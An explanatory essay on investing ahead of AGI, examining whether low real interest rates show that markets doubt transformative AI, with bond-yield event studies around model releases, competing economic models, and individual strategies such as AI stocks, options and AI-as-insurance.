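# Investing ahead of AGI: AI stocks, interest rates and the efficient-market objection

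## Why did low interest rates seem to show that markets do not expect AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and some people who follow their work expect them to succeed within years rather than decades. Anyone who expects this, and thinks that most investors do not, might try to profit from it, most obviously by buying shares. The essay *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* supposes a 10% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years ("timelines" are estimates of when such AI will arrive). In that case, the essay argues, an investor should want shares in the leading AI companies, such as Google, because a machine that outperformed people at every economically relevant task could produce a large fraction of world output.

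The main objection to investing ahead of AGI is that other investors can read the same arguments. According to the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), prices reflect available information, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically by using it. If a trader knew that General Motors would earn unusually high profits next year, and the share price did not reflect this, she would buy the shares to make money until it did. Under the hypothesis, a price can still be badly wrong, as long as nobody can tell in which direction. Nor does one person's large gain on Nvidia shares refute it, since people can earn more than the average by taking more risk, and those who lose money tend not to talk about it.

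The efficient-market hypothesis is hard to test because of what economists call the joint-hypothesis problem, which Eugene Fama set out in 1970. To show that a price is wrong, one needs a theory of what the right price would be. If the actual price differs from the one the theory predicts, either the market is inefficient or the theory is false, and the difference alone is not enough to tell which.

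A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures, so yields rise when prices fall. A real interest rate is an interest rate minus expected inflation. The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields measure the real rate more or less directly. A short seller borrows an asset, sells it, and hopes to buy it back at a lower price. A call option is the right to buy a stock at a fixed price until a set date. It can multiply gains but can also expire worthless. Leverage means investing with borrowed money, which magnifies both gains and losses.

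### Why both utopia and extinction should raise interest rates

In January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published *AGI and the EMH* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its central claim is that if investors expected transformative AI within 30 years or so, long-term real interest rates would be very high, and they were not. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Halperin had once traded inflation-linked bonds for a hedge fund. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, he says the essay grew out of an argument with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later launched his own fund to trade on AGI.

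The theory behind the claim is a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption, both over the same period. ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, which covers both impatience and the chance of not being alive to enjoy it. σ (sigma) is a positive number that measures how strongly people prefer smooth consumption to being poor in one year and rich in another.

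If people expect to be far richer next year, they have little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. Savings become scarce, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate. The σg term represents this effect. If people instead expect AI to kill everyone, they have no reason to save because nobody will be around to spend the money, and ρ rises. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a 50% chance of human extinction next year. If she borrows $10 at a zero real rate, she expects to repay only $5 on average, so she should want to borrow. She would be indifferent at a rate of 100%.

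The argument has force because the predicted effect is large. If σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, both ordinary values in the economics literature, 2% growth implies a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the minimum that the AI forecaster Tom Davidson counts as "explosive", would imply 31%. In the inflation-linked bond data that Chow and colleagues collected, real rates had never passed 5%. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had been below zero as recently as that March. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so the buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power.

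In an appendix, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue for looking at bonds rather than shares because share prices are hard to interpret. The company that builds transformative AI may have no publicly traded shares, as was true of OpenAI at the time. Even good news about growth has an uncertain effect, because a share is worth its future profits discounted at the interest rate, and growth raises both the profits and the rate. If profits grow at g forever, the share price is proportional to 1/(r − g), and under the Ramsey rule r − g equals ρ + (σ − 1)g. When σ = 1, growth has no effect on the price, and when σ is higher, faster growth lowers the price of the average share. The fear of extinction lowers share prices and raises interest rates, so only interest rates rise in response to both the hope of growth and the fear of extinction. This argument applies to shares on average, and a single chipmaker's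 shares could still rise sharply.

### The calculation with uncertain timelines

The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth, which nobody is, so a second version of the model uses probabilities. The chance that transformative AI arrives comes from a smoothed form of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast: 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052, for a cumulative chance of a little over 60% by 2052. Growth is 1.8% a year until the AI arrives. There is then a 15% chance that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals at odds with human ones, in which case the model assumes everyone dies. Otherwise growth jumps to 30% a year. The 15% was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund.

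With those inputs, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if there is no prospect of transformative AI. The market rate was 1.6%, so the model's estimate is too high even without AI. Simple models like this are known to have that problem because they leave out factors such as saving for emergencies. It is therefore fairer to compare 5.9% with the model's own 2.8% than with the market rate, which means Cotra's timelines should add about three percentage points.

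Raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% raises the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a bond payment due in 30 years is worth little to its owner in either case. If humanity is extinct, the payment is worth nothing. If the economy has grown at 30% a year for ten years, people are almost 14 times as rich, and with σ = 1 an extra dollar is worth about a fourteenth of what it was. Nearly all of the bond's value therefore comes from futures in which transformative AI has not arrived or has only just arrived, and its price depends mostly on how likely those futures are. This is also why the uncertain version adds three points to the rate and the certain one adds 28.

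Timelines, by contrast, matter a great deal:

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 (ten years) | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 (five years) | 13.0 |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were not expecting AGI on any timeline as short as Cotra's, and that they were decisively rejecting its arrival within ten years. The second conclusion is safer. During 2022 alone, the US 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points, from −0.4% to 1.6%, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. A move of that size could easily hide the effect of an AGI expectation worth half a point or one point, but not one worth 13 points.

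### Does the link between growth and rates show up in history?

The authors compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with later growth in the United States since 1999, Britain since 1985, Australia since 1995 and Canada since 1991. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Taken at face value, which the authors say is taking it "far too seriously", this pattern implies that the American 10-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponds to growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, far below 30%.

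This evidence is suggestive at best, because the periods overlap, growth in the four countries moves together, and a correlation does not show that expected growth caused the high rates. The paper also compares yields with growth, both unadjusted for inflation, in 39 countries and as far back as 1954. It finds a similar pattern but treats this as weaker evidence. No country in either sample was close to explosive economic growth.

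Human extinction has no precedent to study, so Chow and colleagues looked at evidence on individuals who learn that they will live longer or die sooner. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on schooling. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people who expect to die soon invest less in the future. They do not show that bond traders would react to a forecast of human extinction, and Chow and colleagues concede that lower saving by some individuals need not raise interest rates for a whole economy.

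### Long timelines or a very large mistake

The paper draws two possible conclusions. If markets are pricing AI correctly, transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, and people with short timelines should reconsider. If markets are badly wrong, people who expect AI sooner should borrow cheaply or bet that rates will rise. The paper roughly estimates the potential profit at "easily $1 trillion" in US government bonds alone. It leans towards the first conclusion, because skilled traders seldom miss such a large profit.

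As an example of how sharp markets can be, they cite Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, the American defence think tank, in the 1950s. Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had shot up around the time of the hydrogen bomb tests and correctly inferred that the bomb used lithium, which was then a secret. But that case involved one metal and a fact that some people already knew, whereas investors in 30-year bonds have to anticipate an event that nobody has seen.

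Fama's problem also allows a third explanation for low rates. Investors may expect no transformation, they may be wrong, or the Ramsey rule may be a poor guide to how bonds would respond to one. Chow and colleagues reply that every mainstream model contains some version of the rule. They consider the argument from interest rates the best outside view available, but "only one model among a mixture of models" that one should consult about timelines, a caveat that people who repeat the argument often omit.

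Much of their later work is on the third branch. By November 2023 the essay had become an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which focused less on how a believer in AGI should invest and more on how economists could use real rates to forecast AI. The paper finds the same link between expected AI and higher real rates in several families of model, with exceptions. Rates need not rise if the growth is risky enough that people save against the bad outcomes, if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', or if new goods keep an extra dollar as valuable as it is now. Others have since gone further, including Caleb Maresca. In his model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), transformative AI pushes rates down.

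The paper also uses professional forecasters' ten-year expectations of growth and inflation, from a dataset covering 89 countries, to show that real rates are higher where and when forecasters expect more growth. When expected growth rises by one percentage point, the real rate rises by about half a point on average across the paper's estimates. If that held for explosive growth, the worked example would end nearer 17% than 31%, which is still far outside anything in the data. But expected growth accounts for only 1% to 27% of the movement in rates, depending on the test, and a section meant to establish causation, using news about patents, was still unwritten in that draft. Yet the abstract of the December 2024 version, retitled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, states that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates.

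With that much noise, the rate is only a rough measure of what markets expect, and Halperin now presents it that way. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, he calls the argument a "gut check" on 30% growth and says that even 5% growth, astounding by American standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates. He also thinks it quite plausible that AI companies will make a great deal of money in a boom like that of the late 1990s, without an economic explosion. Accepting everything in the 2023 essay therefore doesn't settle whether to buy Nvidia stock.

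## Do interest rates really reveal what investors expect of AI?

The argument from interest rates depends on traders acting on their beliefs. Critics of the 2023 essay replied that someone who foresees transformative AI has little reason to act. If she bets that long-term rates will rise, and the bet pays off only when the AI arrives, she will by then be either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters.

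The same reasoning works backwards from the arrival date. An asset that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives is useless to whoever holds it on the last ordinary day, so nobody should buy it the day before, or the day before that. Rates could still rise if people in general decided to save less, but a few well-informed investors can't raise them by spending more themselves. The world's balance sheets add up to at least $500 trillion, so it would probably take tens of millions of people saving less. On this view, interest rates reflect the expectations of well-off consumers more than those of the best-informed traders.

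The objection is much weaker if the date is uncertain. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance within ten years may still have years to spend a profit. She may also expect property rights to survive, in which case wealth could matter more after AGI than before it. And she can borrow at a low fixed rate and spend the money now, without waiting for a bet to pay off. Some investors with short timelines like cheap 30-year mortgages for this reason. But they put most of their money into AI shares, where they expect higher returns, so they have little direct influence on bond prices.

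Investors who expect AGI soon may also have too little money to move interest rates. In the debate over the essay, one such investor guessed that less than $1 trillion was invested on the view that AGI would arrive by the 2030s. Defenders of the essay replied that prices can move without much trading, and that the best-informed people have the strongest incentive to trade. That is true if other investors recognise who is well informed. If they think AGI is far-fetched, they will take the other side of the trade, and the minority will need years of profits before it can move the price. On this view, low rates do show what most wealthy investors expect, but those investors are wrong.

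Another worry is that the gains from AI may go to a small group. Most people would then have no reason to save less, and those who feared for their jobs might save more. The essay argued in reply that prices weight people by their wealth, so they mainly reflect the expectations of the people who own most of it. That works if the people who expect to get rich also set the price of safe bonds. Two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca reach opposite conclusions, which shows how much depends on this condition.

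### Why one economist's two models disagree

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that AI replaces all human labour on arrival and that wages then go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on how much capital it owns at that moment relative to other households, and a parameter λ (lambda) sets the strength of this effect. With λ = 0, every household gets an equal share, and the model reduces to the no-extinction case of Chow and colleagues' model. With λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more of the AI labour.

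Only capital counts towards the share. A household that lends a dollar has a dollar less invested in capital when the AI arrives, so it will lend only if the interest makes up for the lost claim. Every household saves more to get ahead of the others, and since the households are identical, none of them does. The effect on rates is large, whether the timelines come from Ajeya Cotra or from Metaculus, a platform that combines many people's forecasts:

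| Timelines and rule for sharing AI labour | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, equal shares (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra, in proportion to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus, equal shares (λ = 0) | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus, in proportion to wealth (λ = 1) | 16.34% | 12.47% |

If this model were right, low rates would be even stronger evidence against short timelines than Chow and colleagues claimed. But in the model, households initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

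Only the long-term rate carries much information about an event that is probably years away. In the equal-shares rows, where there is no race for AI labour, Cotra's timelines barely move the one-year rate from the level of about 2.8% it would have in Maresca's model if nobody expected AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is therefore mistaken to cite a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years.

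In Maresca's 2026 model, which Marginal Revolution quoted, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even when AI spreads very quickly.

The two models predict opposite effects on interest rates because the 2026 model no longer treats all households alike. In the 2025 model, everyone can buy the capital that brings a share of AI labour, so bonds have to pay well to compete with it. In the 2026 model, as the newsletter publisher Blockworks explains, some people live on their wages and have no access to risky markets. They expect AI to take their income, so they save heavily in safe assets, the only ones open to them, and this pushes down the yields on those assets. The owners of AI get much richer, but their gains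 show up in the return on risky assets.

The 2026 model therefore offers an answer to the essay's reply about wealth, but it relies on a strong assumption. Pension funds, banks and hedge funds hold many US government bonds, and most of them can also buy shares. American households also aren't behaving like the worried savers in the model. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* (2026) finds no evidence of precautionary saving, and the personal saving rate is near historic lows.

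### What happened to bond yields when new models came out

Theory alone can't settle whether expectations about AI raise or lower interest rates, but bond traders' reactions to AI news might. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US bond yields around major model releases. Their July 2026 version covers 30 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If the 2023 argument is right and AI news raised expectations of growth or extinction, yields should have risen.

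Yields on both ordinary government bonds and inflation-protected ones (TIPS) fell around the release of new AI models. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted for about six weeks after the release. It usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which may be because outside testers had some of the models early.

Many other things moved bonds in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often a fall that large would occur by chance. In one test, they drew 30 random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and repeated this 5,000 times. This test is valid if labs choose release dates within a year more or less at random. In a second test, they kept the real dates and shifted the series of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for labs that time their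 releases in response to each other, but it requires a long stretch of later data, so they had to drop the releases after early July 2025.

They also split the releases using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will be announced. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for the number of bonds they tested:

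| Test and window around the release | All 30 releases | 17 releases with earlier forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random dates, 15 trading days each side | 0.039 | 0.007 |
| Random dates, 30 trading days each side | 0.132 | 0.040 |
| Shifted yields, 15 trading days each side | 0.080 | 0.030 |
| Shifted yields, 30 trading days each side | 0.150 | 0.120 |

By the usual 0.05 standard, the evidence that yields fell within three weeks of a release is fairly good, and it is stronger for releases that brought AGI forecasts forward. The evidence that the fall lasts for six weeks is weaker. Yields did not change significantly around the 13 releases that pushed forecasts back. When the releases are ranked by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, the two rankings match quite well over three weeks, with a correlation of 0.61 for 10-year TIPS, but not over six.

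Thirty events is a small sample, and other news may have moved bonds around some of them. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors had other reasons to buy safe bonds. Dropping any single date makes little difference, but dropping certain sets of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant. At long maturities, the result still holds when the comparison dates are those of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or government bond auctions. That makes it less likely that the result arose because labs released models near other events that move bonds.

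### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

Andrews and Farboodi start with a simple model in which one representative person stands for all investors. It applies to the interest rate that bond prices imply for lending that begins ten years from now, by which time AI could have affected growth. For changes in that rate, the model comes down to:

change in rate ≈ γ × change in expected growth + change in the annual chance of an extreme outcome

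Here γ (gamma) measures aversion to risk and plays the same role as σ in the Ramsey rule. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. The rate fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points per release. If γ = 2 and growth expectations explain the whole fall, investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points each time. If extreme outcomes explain the whole fall, investors lowered their estimate of the annual chance of one by 0.098 points. Growing uncertainty about growth, which could also lower rates, seems to have played little part.

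Both readings are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, investors would have to have lowered the annual growth they expected by a total of 1.47 percentage points, which is most of normal US growth, or lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. They would have to have done so mostly when AI was progressing faster than forecasters had expected. Andrews and Farboodi call the numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

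Interest rates can at least show that extreme outcomes don't fully explain the changes in bond prices. Ordinary bonds and TIPS would be equally worthless after extinction or in a world of unlimited plenty, so a change in the chance of either should move their prices in the same proportion. But ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS at long maturities, which suggests that expected inflation fell as well.

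Interest rates can stay low even when investors expect a lot from AI. In Maresca's 2026 model, this is because good news for AI can be bad news for the people who buy safe bonds. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, gives another reason. He assumes that AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save more of it as they get richer. The long-run interest rate is ρ/(1 + θW), where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ (theta) is the strength of their wish to accumulate, so the rate falls as their wealth grows. In Fornaro and Wolf's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026), AI similarly lowers the rate by reducing the share of income that goes to workers, who spend more of their income than owners do.

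Caballero's model fits the release data less well than it first appears to. In the July 2026 version, companies' demand for investment raises the interest rate during the boom, and the rate falls only after they have built enough AI capital. If so, short-term yields should rise on good news about AI, or at least fall less than long-term ones. But Andrews and Farboodi found that TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around the releases that brought AGI forecasts forward.

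A third explanation, which Kung, Lustig and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), is that faster growth makes US government debt safer. Tax revenue rises with the economy, while most spending hardly responds. On the Congressional Budget Office's figures, if annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. An extra 0.1 points of growth would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 0.7 points, even after allowing for higher real rates. A very small improvement in expected growth would then be enough to explain a 0.1-point fall in yields around a release.

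This explanation allows for investors who are optimistic about AI and still buy bonds, but it depends on Congress not giving away the extra revenue the way it gave away the surpluses of the late 1990s. Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of safer debt in the price of insurance against a US default and found no clear pattern. But better public finances could lower yields even if the risk of default stays the same. Investors also demand a term premium, extra yield for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones, and they may demand less of it when public finances improve. The investment firm PIMCO estimates in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that falling term premia account for about half of the drop in long-term yields around AI releases.

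None of these accounts explains why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 faster releases and 0.5 points around the 13 slower ones. But most of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was above 95% from late 2023 onwards.

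### Does it matter who can use the model?

All the models in that sample are closed, meaning that the lab does not release the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 24 closed and 23 open models. The 30-year yield fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points after closed releases, much as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after open ones. With both kinds combined, the effect was close to zero, so the implausible running total of lost growth largely disappears.

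The gap between open and closed releases is the best-supported part of this result. The rise after open releases is less certain, and in some tests Björkegren could not distinguish it from the general trend in yields. The gap is smaller for TIPS (0.15 to 0.18 points) than for ordinary bonds (0.27 to 0.30).

Open models tend to be weaker than closed ones, and many are Chinese, but neither difference explained the pattern. Whether AGI forecasts had moved earlier or later also made no difference in Björkegren's sample. This is a problem for Andrews and Farboodi, whose strongest results depend on that split. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around the faster releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

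If the contrast is real, it favours explanations based on who gets the money. Closed models could concentrate the gains among a few companies and their shareholders, as Maresca and Caballero assume, while open models could spread them and encourage many more firms to borrow and invest. The idea that AI makes government debt safer fits the contrast less well, since growth from open models should bring in tax revenue too. Björkegren leaves the cause open and allows that labs may release the two kinds of model at systematically different times.

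Yields have tended to fall on news that should have raised them if the 2023 argument were right. Unless this is chance, a low rate can't by itself show that investors expect little from AI. But movements of a tenth of a percentage point are weak evidence of how bonds would behave if investors became convinced that 30% growth was coming. The Ramsey effect might then outweigh everything else.

### Real yields in 2026

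Real yields have risen since the essay came out. The 10-year TIPS yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.36% by 13 July 2026, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026), which uses Treasury data. The 30-year yield also started at 1.6% and had reached 2.75% by the time of Halperin's 2026 interview. In the 2023 calibration, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise yields by about that much.

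But interest rates could have risen for many other reasons. In May 2026 the yield on ordinary 30-year Treasury bonds reached its highest level since 2007, and Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) cites inflation fears, changing expectations of Federal Reserve policy and heavy borrowing by technology companies. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors now pay less for the safety of US government bonds, whose prices fall on bad news about the public finances.

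AI can raise yields even if no one expects AGI. The Dallas Fed (2026) estimated this year's AI-related borrowing through investment-grade bonds at around $300 billion. Allowing for their long terms, these bonds could add about an eighth as much interest-rate risk to the market as government borrowing does, and investors want a higher yield for taking on that risk. The effect may be fading, since MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that investors have begun to treat the technology companies' bonds less like government debt. Rising share prices also raise yields because they lead shareholders to spend more. The Minneapolis Fed estimates this extra spending at about three cents for each additional dollar of stock wealth. Companies would borrow and shareholders would spend in this way even if they expected AI to be only a profitable new technology.

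## Should an individual buy AI stocks?

An investor may have two reasons to buy AI stocks ahead of AGI. She may think the market underestimates AI and so expect an excess return, meaning more than the risk she takes would normally earn. This requires the efficient-market hypothesis to fail. Or she may fear that AI will take her job and want to own something that would gain value if it did. This insurance can make sense even if every share price is right, just as fire insurance makes sense for a homeowner who knows that the insurer expects to profit.

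### Does the market underestimate AI?

Anyone who thinks individuals should buy AI stocks needs to know how much AI progress share prices already reflect, and nobody has a good way to find out. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish consider it futile to infer AGI timelines from share prices. One reader of their appendix pointed out that Nvidia was then worth about $400 billion, but nobody could observe what it would be worth without the prospect of an AI boom. Comparing AI companies with other companies removes some of the effect of interest rates, but it can't show whether investors expect AGI or only strong chip sales.

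One argument for buying anyway is that being wrong costs little. If prices are right, an amateur can't pick shares that will predictably do badly, because a hedge fund could then get rich by doing the opposite. Amateurs do underperform, but mostly because of fees, taxes, badly timed trades and too few holdings. A modest tilt towards AI companies, held for years, avoids most of those costs and could pay well if the market has underpriced them. The argument doesn't justify frequent trading or putting everything into one stock.

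In 2023, three people with finance experience discussed on the forum LessWrong how to build a portfolio for AGI. A quantitative trader wanted shares in Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. He also favoured call options lasting several years and a short position in long-term bonds. A biotech investor preferred broad index funds, which would hold any company that became enormous, and doubted that an amateur could beat them with 15 hours of research. The host thought this deferred too much to the market and settled on about half in index funds, 20% in a technology or AI fund, 3–5% in each of the six companies and 2–5% in options.

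About a year later, a reader calculated that the six stocks, weighted by company size, had returned 60% a year. Another put their Sharpe ratio (the return above cash divided by its volatility) at 2.0, the minimum his old hedge fund required for a trade. But an AI index fund mentioned in the same discussion returned 12% in 2024, while a general technology fund returned 34%. The AI fund's largest holdings included MicroStrategy, in effect a leveraged bet on cryptocurrency. Its investors were right about AI but still bought the wrong shares. One good year for six technology stocks during a boom also can't show whether the trader had an edge.

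*My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy*, a LessWrong post from 2024, proposes buying two- to three-year call options on the whole stock market, which let the holder buy an index at 30–40% above its current level. Suppose the index stands at 100 and an option to buy it at 135 costs 3. If the index ends at 130, the buyer loses the 3 she paid. If it ends at 170, she receives 35, almost 12 times what she paid. The post presents the options both as a bet that options traders were underestimating the chance of such a rise and as insurance in case AI made the investor's skills worthless.

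His options had doubled in value within months, though he admitted that announcements from the Federal Reserve had helped. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended 2023 at about 4,770 and stood at 7,401 on 2 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). A three-year call on it at 35% above the starting level would now pay about 20 in the example, or nearly seven times its cost, but that is the result of one favourable period. Another reader cited research from 2013 which found that such options lost money on average, perhaps because people who like gambling bid up the price. Nobody in the discussion knew whether this was still true.

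### How the bond trade has done

The 2023 essay on interest rates suggested betting that long-term yields would rise. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. If Cotra's timelines should add three points to yields, a bond with a duration of 20 would lose about 3 × 20 = 60%, and a short seller would gain that much. But this rule is accurate only for small changes. For a 20-year zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at the end, a rise in yield from 1.6% to 4.6% multiplies the price by

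(1.016 / 1.046)^20 ≈ 0.56

so the loss is about 44%.

Long-term real yields actually rose much less, from 1.6% to about 2.75%. If that rise had happened overnight, the same bond's price would have fallen 20%. Because it took more than three years, the bond is closer to paying out, which recovers part of the loss. Someone who shorted the bond in January 2023 would owe a bond worth about 12% less, after inflation, than when she sold it. Her profit would also depend on the broker's fees and the interest she earned on the proceeds.

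Shares did far better. The S&P 500 rose from about 3,840 at the end of 2022 to 7,401, a gain of 93% before dividends. Nvidia's market value rose roughly fivefold, from about $400 billion to $2 trillion by early 2024. The comparison is a little unfair to the bond trade, which ties up less money and so allows a larger position, but a larger position also means larger losses if yields fall first. One of the LessWrong investors warned that somebody who bets too early can run out of money before being proved right.

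### One investor's record as a test of the EMH

The computer engineer Wei Dai had always kept his savings in index funds. On 10 February 2020 he put about 10% of them into put options on the S&P 500. A put is the right to sell at a fixed price, so it gains value when the market falls. The puts lost about 40% in the first week. Then investors realized how serious COVID-19 was, and at their peak the puts were worth 30 to 50 times what he had paid. He sold in stages and made about ten times his money, which was enough to double his portfolio.

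Many LessWrong readers took one spectacular bet on the virus as evidence against the efficient-market hypothesis, since the information about the virus had been public. Defenders replied that a single successful bet could be luck, and wanted to see a long record of high returns for the risk taken.

Dai then traded more or less full-time for about two years and became less confident. In *How to bet against civilizational adequacy?* (2022), he wrote that beating professionals by picking stocks was "actually pretty hard". Apart from the puts, he thought he had succeeded only when government stimulus cheques brought inexperienced buyers into the market, or when ethical rules kept professionals out of an industry.

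Coal was one such industry, with companies so cheap that some would earn their entire value in under two years if coal prices held. Dai thought their shares might also partly hedge a gradual AI takeoff, since an economy that doubled every few years would need a lot of electricity and steel. About two years later, his coal shares were roughly where they had started. He was right that the war in Ukraine would continue and keep Russian energy off the market, but two mild winters and a Chinese property slump pushed coal prices down.

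By February 2026 Dai estimated that his portfolio had grown about ninefold in six years. Without the initial doubling, it had grown about 4.5-fold, or around 28% a year, compared with 2.3-fold, or 15% a year, for the S&P 500. That gap is large to attribute to luck, but he called the figures very rough and said luck was hard to rule out without analyzing how much risk he had taken. He tried to calculate his Sharpe ratio from more than 1,000 account statements, but gave up when he couldn't explain a 20% drop between the first two he checked. His record is some evidence that an unusually able amateur can sometimes beat the market, particularly in a panic, but it is little help in deciding whether Nvidia is cheap.

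### AI stocks as insurance

For many people, future wages are worth more than everything they own, and AGI could wipe those wages out. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how this fear might affect share prices. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote a specification, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from it.

In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden jump in AI productivity. Total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical investor's share of it halves, which leaves her with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what she had before. Meanwhile, AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, and other companies' dividends to only 1.2 times. With the risk aversion that Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth 0.75^−4, or about 3.2 times, as much to her as before. AI stocks pay best when she most needs the money, so she is willing to pay more for them:

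| Annual chance of the jump | AI stocks: price as a multiple of dividends | Other stocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

These figures leave out extinction. If a fifth of the jumps killed everyone, the ratio in the last row would fall to 1.7, because insurance would have no value in those cases.

The table shows that AI stocks could be expensive without anyone being too optimistic about profits, but its inputs are illustrative, so it can't show that fear of AI explains today's valuations. If fear does explain them, a buyer should expect AI stocks to return less on average than other stocks, because they also serve as insurance. How much to buy would then depend on how her own position differs from the typical investor's. A young programmer has more to lose from AI than most people, so she has a reason to hold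 more AI stock than an index fund does. Someone who works for an AI company and is paid partly in shares has a reason to hold less.

The people who most need this insurance can often afford very little of it. If a programmer has $20,000 in AI stocks and they triple, she gains $40,000, less than a year's pay for most programmers. Call options could multiply the payout, but she would lose her whole stake if the boom came after they expired.

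Even a rich investor can't insure herself fully in Chen's model, because much of the gain goes to founders, private shareholders and companies that don't exist yet. Dai once turned down an early investment in Anthropic that would have returned 350 times his money. Most people never had such an offer, but since 19 November 2026 anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic's shares on Nasdaq. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering came to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that up to 20% of the shares were for individual investors.

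By the time Anthropic went public, earlier investors had already received most of the growth, since a private funding round in May had valued the company at $965 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 three trading days later, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. Someone who bought at the opening price had lost more than a quarter of her money. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, describes a wider retreat from AI stocks that week. People who don't want to choose whether to buy may end up owning some of the shares anyway, since Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects index funds and workplace pension plans to hold them over time.

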